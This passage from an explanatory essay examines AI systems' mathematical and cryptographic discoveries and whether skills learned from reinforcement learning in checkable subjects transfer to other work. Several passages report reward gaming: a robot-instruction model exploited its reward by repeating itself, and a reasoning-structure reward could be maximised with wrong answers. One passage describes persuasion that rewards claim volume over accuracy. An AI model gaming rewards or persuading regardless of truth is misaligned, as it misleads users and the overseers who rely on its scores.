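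So an expert chose the direction, and the model supplied steps that he had not seen and didn't yet fully understand. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". This case is strong evidence that a person with a model can go beyond what any person had done, but weaker evidence about what the model could do alone.

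Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may also have been close to a proof. On the same day, he released an incomplete one of about 900 pages, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, said it was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo said it was in no state to submit.

### Theoretical attacks on encryption

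Ten days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting two new encryption standards because a large quantum computer could break older ones, and the security of the new standards depends on how hard certain lattice problems are to solve. An unreleased version of Claude had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any previously known method, but only at sizes far beyond those in use.

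A method can be faster in theory and useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that the old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes $2^{50\sqrt{n}}$.

| Key size | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2⁴⁰⁰ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 2,500 | 2²⁵⁰⁰ steps | 2²⁵⁰⁰ steps |
| 10,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps |

If real keys have a size of 400, the discovery changes nothing today. But it shows that making keys longer adds less security than people had thought.

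An independent panel of cryptographers saw the results before publication and reached much the same conclusion about the real algorithm. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that they called the attack "galactic", a term for methods that have a theoretical advantage but need an impossible amount of computation. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the lowest security levels of the standards. The panel expects researchers to improve it but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical. Anthropic says that the result slightly lowers its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice, and that the other three papers raise its confidence in lattices with less structure.

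The checking is less advanced than for the Riemann proof. Anthropic published Lean proofs, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, and no human mathematician had independently checked the mathematics. An earlier result was much easier to confirm. In July, Anthropic reported that another Claude model had found, mostly autonomously, an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody had deployed. The attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys.

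On 2 December three US government bodies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A US official said that the National Security Agency's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice result, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Governments have good reason to keep the details secret, but without them outsiders can't judge whether the discoveries were new or how much people contributed.

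### A test by date

When a model solves an open problem today, it is hard to know whether people were about to solve it too. Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a past discovery, then see whether it can make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed this as a test of general intelligence. He would train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

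The test would show whether a model can use the records of one period to reach an idea that changed the next. Its difficulty depends heavily on the cut-off date. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and by 1911 he had predicted that gravity bends light. A model with Hassabis's cut-off could learn from both papers, but it would still have to connect them with the existing mathematics of curved spaces and find the right equations. A 1906 cut-off would exclude both papers and make the test much harder.

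A group in Zurich and Cologne has trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, less than a hundredth of the amount used to train Astra. The version with the earliest cutoff uses text only up to 1913. The group built the models mainly to study what people of the time thought. If such a small model failed to discover general relativity, that would be very weak evidence that a large one would fail too.

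Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on English text from before 1931, when no digital computers existed. Shown a few examples of programs, it could write some very simple new ones. For example, given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is generalisation to something absent from its training data, but it is far from a discovery. The model also knew some facts about the Second World War, so its training data must have included some later text, perhaps from wrongly dated documents.

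Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's test with a small model trained on text from before 1900. When he described the experiments that had led to modern physics, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully. His questions also helped it a great deal, because he already knew which experiments had turned out to matter, and identifying them is part of making the discovery. A sentence that resembles Einstein's idea is also much less than a theory with equations that make correct predictions.

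No model trained only on old text appears to have produced a major later theory. The test is worth repeating with larger models, but text from before 1911 is limited, and developers can get more only by digitising what survives.

### Searching human ideas or going beyond them

In these cases, the systems may be searching quickly through combinations of human ideas, or they may be doing things that no person could. The first reading is impossible to refute if every combination counts, because general relativity also combined earlier ideas, and every Lean proof consists of steps from definitions that people wrote. To learn anything from the cases, we have to ask whether a capable person could have reached the result with the same materials, and whether the system introduced an idea that people then found useful elsewhere.

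AlphaEvolve's matrix method fits the first reading well. The system found it by trying and scoring an enormous number of programs, and mathematicians could understand and adapt the result within weeks. The work on Navier–Stokes involved a search that no individual could have carried out. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person writing 5,000 a day more than 70,000 years. But people with AI tools were approaching a solution with far less work, so such a large search may not have been necessary.

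If people can't follow a proof, that is only weak evidence that it lies beyond human thought. Alpöge said his Lean code was "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and it passed the same checks. The original was unreadable mostly because it was badly written. Even so, Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with AI's help, reduced the main step to 13 statements without proving any of them outright.

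The Riemann proof could give better evidence for choosing between the two readings. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. If mathematicians find such an idea in Claude's part of the proof and use it to solve other problems, the system will have contributed more than speed. The first reading will look more plausible if they find that each of Claude's steps was one an expert would have tried next. A completed proof by Masullo would show that a person could reach the result alone, though not as quickly.

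Researchers could also test this with a controlled experiment, giving a model the statement of the hypothesis without Alpöge's two ideas. The model's training text would have to end before he published. If the model succeeded, that would show it didn't need his guidance. Failure would suggest that his choice of direction mattered a great deal, particularly if the model succeeded once it received the ideas.

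These cases show that AI systems trained on human records are not limited to what people already know. The Riemann proof, the two Erdős solutions and AlphaEvolve's improvements were not in the human record, and people or programs independent of the models could confirm them. The cases don't support the claim that imitation alone can make such discoveries, because the leading models also learned from rewards and most of the results relied on a checker.

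## Whether gains in checkable subjects carry over to the rest

Most of the new results that AI systems have found are in mathematics and computing, where a program can check an answer. Lawyers, managers and teachers mostly do work that programs can't check. Models trained with rewards might still become good at such work, either because practice in checkable subjects improves their reasoning in general or because developers find other ways to score it. If neither happens, these models could surpass people in a few subjects without becoming generally intelligent.

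### Exact, cheap and fast checks

Mathematics and programming suit reward training because a program can check an answer exactly, in moments and at almost no cost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, which 1,000 computers could check in an hour and a half at one second each. At ten minutes each, 490 people would need about a year to mark them.

Other kinds of work lack one or more of these advantages.

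| What is missing | Example | Obstacle to practice |
|---|---|---|
| A quick result | Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks | The outcome takes years |
| An agreed standard | Writing a novel or a research paper | Qualified judges disagree |
| A second attempt | Negotiating a merger | Nobody can restore the starting position and try again |
| All three | Reforming a country's schools | Results are slow and disputed, and each country has only one school system |

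Even specialists can disagree a lot. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

A model can still learn from a judge who makes random mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 75 per cent of good papers and 25 per cent of bad ones. Over many attempts, good papers will receive three times as much reward as bad ones, so training will favour them. A consistent bias does more harm: if the judge prefers papers with more equations, further practice will only teach the model to add equations.

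Many jobs include both work that can be checked quickly and work that can't. A program can check whether a lawyer's brief cites real cases, but it may take months to find out whether the argument persuades a judge. So it matters how far skill at the first kind helps with the second.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. The researchers measured this with an index:

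$$\text{transfer}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 and its science score rises from 50 to 55, the relative gains are 50 and 10 per cent. The index is the science gain as a percentage of the mathematics gain, which is 20 in this case. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tests. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

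These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for each correct final answer and trained another to imitate a larger model's long solutions, after discarding the incorrect ones. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning (programming, science, medicine, planning) | Tasks that need little reasoning |
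|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Much of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7 per cent and both trained models scored above 65. Without that test, reinforcement learning raised the average by nearly 10 points and imitation by about one.

Imitation may also have harmed performance on the easier tasks less than the scores suggest. One of these tests consists mostly of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains invented information, and the imitating model scored 2.3 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model probably failed to answer in the required form.

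Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less harm than imitation because the model learns from its own attempts and so stays close to the way it already writes, while imitation pulls it towards another writer's style. The predictions of the model trained by reinforcement learning changed much less than the imitating model's. But on tasks that need little reasoning, its internal states moved almost as far from the base model's (36.9 on the researchers' scale, compared with 38.2 for the imitating model), so the size of that shift can't explain why one model improved and the other got so much worse.

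### Familiar tasks with new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested transfer by changing the rules of a task after training. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is imitation of worked examples.) In one task, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, two sixes and a two add up to 24 if the king is worth 10, but if it is worth 13, the model needs a different calculation, such as (13 − 6 ÷ 6) × 2.

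In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, and then had to give them as "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

| Task with the new rule | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
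| Streets, described in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Imitation had clearly made the model worse at following a rule in the prompt. The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the losses from imitation. Changing the value of a king is also a small step compared with moving from card games to contract law. Chu and colleagues also found that the model needed some imitation before reinforcement learning, to learn to answer in a consistent format.

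Whether imitation narrows a model depends largely on what it imitates. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, rewrote programming problems as ordinary prose questions and used the original programs to work out the correct steps. On five tests of general reasoning, a small Qwen model's average rose from 62.5 to 65.2 with imitation and to 65.0 with reinforcement learning. When the model was trained instead on the original programming problems, its score on one set of varied reasoning tasks fell from 76.0 to 43.9. The researchers think the familiar format of programming contests encourages a model to recall a stock solution instead of working one out.

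*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes improving imitation by filtering the examples. It notes that small models can learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model than through reinforcement learning, though the skill may transfer less well.

### More varied practice

The AI companies' bet on general skills depends on a huge variety of practice tasks. Writing thousands is slow, so *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to generate new tasks by joining existing ones. The method starts with 300 small programs that each set a problem and check the answer. If one program's output can serve as another's input, the two can form a longer problem.

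Some of the combined problems hide the order of the steps. For example, a model might have to turn 3 into 14 using "double it" and "add 4". Doubling first gives 10, so it has to add first. The researchers trained two models on single problems and on combined ones, using the same number of problems, and tested them on six benchmarks not used in the training.

| | Before training | Single problems | Combined problems |
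|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Combining 50 of the programs worked about as well as using all 300 separately. The first model also improved by 4.0 points at following instructions and by 3.5 at answering questions about long documents, though neither task is much like the practice problems. But these gains are small, and a program can mark the answers on these benchmarks too. The experiment shows that gains carry over from some checkable tasks to others, but not that they carry over to writing or management.

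*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to physical tasks, though only in simulation. A model that can read images told a robot how to push blocks into patterns, using short instructions such as "push the blue cube to the green star". It learned from another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, which served as the expert. The researchers trained it on up to nine kinds of pattern and tested it on five others.

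| How the model learned | Average success on the five new patterns |
|---|---|
| Copied the expert's instructions | 29.3% |
| Copied the expert's instructions, with more examples | 31.6% |
| Copied the expert's reasoning and instructions | 34.9% |
| Copied the expert's reasoning and instructions, then practised with rewards | 39.9% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the fully trained model beat a model trained only to copy instructions on all five new patterns. But the fully trained model differed in two ways, since it reasoned before giving an instruction and had also practised with rewards. On the same examples, copying the reasoning as well as the instructions added 5.6 points, and practice with rewards then added another 5. The fully trained model did worse than the copying model on one pattern that both had trained on, scoring 47.8 per cent against 58.1. The original model did better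 than both on diagonal lines, one of the new patterns.

### Substitutes for an exact check

No simple test shows whether a robot's next instruction is good, so Wu and colleagues had another language model compare each instruction with the expert's, using a written scoring guide. A developer could use a similar method for medical advice, with a guide that gives two points for asking about allergies and three for recognising an emergency. A guide breaks a vague judgement into questions that a model can answer fairly consistently. On a sample of 100 cases, the model that scored the robot instructions agreed with the majority of three people almost as well as the people agreed with one another.

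This can again limit the model to human level, since a brilliant suggestion that the guide doesn't mention gets no reward. The limit depends on what information goes into the reward. Wu's model made V shapes 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for the expert, probably because the reward stage used only the expert's successful attempts and so included information about what had worked. But the model could also exploit the reward by repeating itself, which it learned to do because the expert often gave the same instruction several times in a row. The researchers had to remove those repetitions from the training data.

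Another substitute is to reward the form of a model's reasoning and ignore its answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, sort the steps of each response into kinds, such as planning, calculating and checking, and draw a link between any two kinds that follow one another. The reward is

$$\frac{C}{2}+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

where *C* measures how often two kinds that are linked to a third are also linked to each other, and *L* is the average number of links between one kind and another. The idea is that good reasoning moves easily between different kinds of step.

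This reward raised a small Qwen model's average on four mathematics tests from 64.5 to 72.2, slightly above the 71.7 it reached with rewards for correct answers. Since the reward contained no information about which answers were right, it probably drew out abilities the model already had. The model's score on open-ended tasks such as planning and creative writing also rose, from 29.9 to 39.0, but other AI models marked those tasks.

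A model could easily game this reward. A response that plans, calculates and then checks has a *C* of 0 and an *L* of 4/3, for a reward of 0.43. If it then goes back to planning, each kind of step is linked to the other two, so *C* and *L* both become 1 and the reward rises to its maximum of 1. The answer could be wrong in both cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is only a proxy for good reasoning and that a model could exploit it.

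A developer can also measure how people respond, such as whether they give money or change their minds. Silver and Sutton would count this as a grounded reward, so it need not limit the model to human ability. But a model rewarded for changing people's minds would learn to say whatever persuades them, whether or not it is true.

### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of response in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as a test and not as a reward. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

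| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

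The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A tie is still an expert performance, but the result suggests that the AI had won by saying more rather than by finding better arguments.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were wrong. Training a model to maximise persuasion would therefore do little to make it accurate. Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect on the people the researchers could reach had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

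These results are strong evidence that models trained on human text can surpass experts at a task no program can grade, at least in text conversations between strangers. They are much weaker evidence about whether gains in checkable subjects carry over to such tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models from several companies, prompted to persuade by providing information. Those models had learned from human text and then from some form of reward, but the study didn't compare them with versions that had never practised mathematics or programming.

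### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on much longer work. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing credit. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

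The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

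AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults that Kirgis and colleagues found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. The agreement between the AI and human assessments suggests that AI reviewers might eventually provide a reward for training AI to do research. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers could recognise a good one or would have rejected any paper.

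The agents succeeded when they could quickly see whether something worked, but failed when they had to judge whether an idea deserved more time. Poor transfer of skill from checkable tasks to research could explain this, but so could the agents' tendency to forget instructions over the six days and handle time badly. The study did not examine how Anthropic had trained the model, so it can't show whether different rewards would have helped.

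Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

### Records of real work

If skills transfer poorly, developers will need training data from each kind of work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an argument that this need will hold AI back even after it can do much of its own research. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, says much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because people's skills are in their heads or depend on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would need more time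 to learn to use the data. He expects delays like these to add up to several years.

Experts' time is already scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that tasks about attacks on AI systems require specialists, and that the number available to hire is limited. He said developers who try to go too quickly will "just produce slop".

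Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies that automated research will produce ways for AI to learn from much less data. He considers this possible because people already do it. He expects that if a model can quickly learn many different skills on a computer, its learning method will also work elsewhere, so a small sample of real work might be enough. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he thinks the market "will find a way".

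More efficient learning would help with some shortages of training examples. If a model needed 10,000 worked examples of a skill and the available experts could produce 500 a month, collecting them would take 20 months. A model that learned ten times as efficiently would need only 1,000 examples, which the experts could produce in two months. But if each example has to include an outcome that takes five years, more efficient learning won't shorten the wait for the first one.

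Davidson's reply also depends on AI succeeding at research, which Kirgis's agents failed at. Some of this research is easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human results at speeding up the training of small language models, where a program can measure each improvement. But a better general way of learning would be harder to recognise. Somebody would have to give a model an unfamiliar job for a few weeks to test whether the method lets it learn from that experience.
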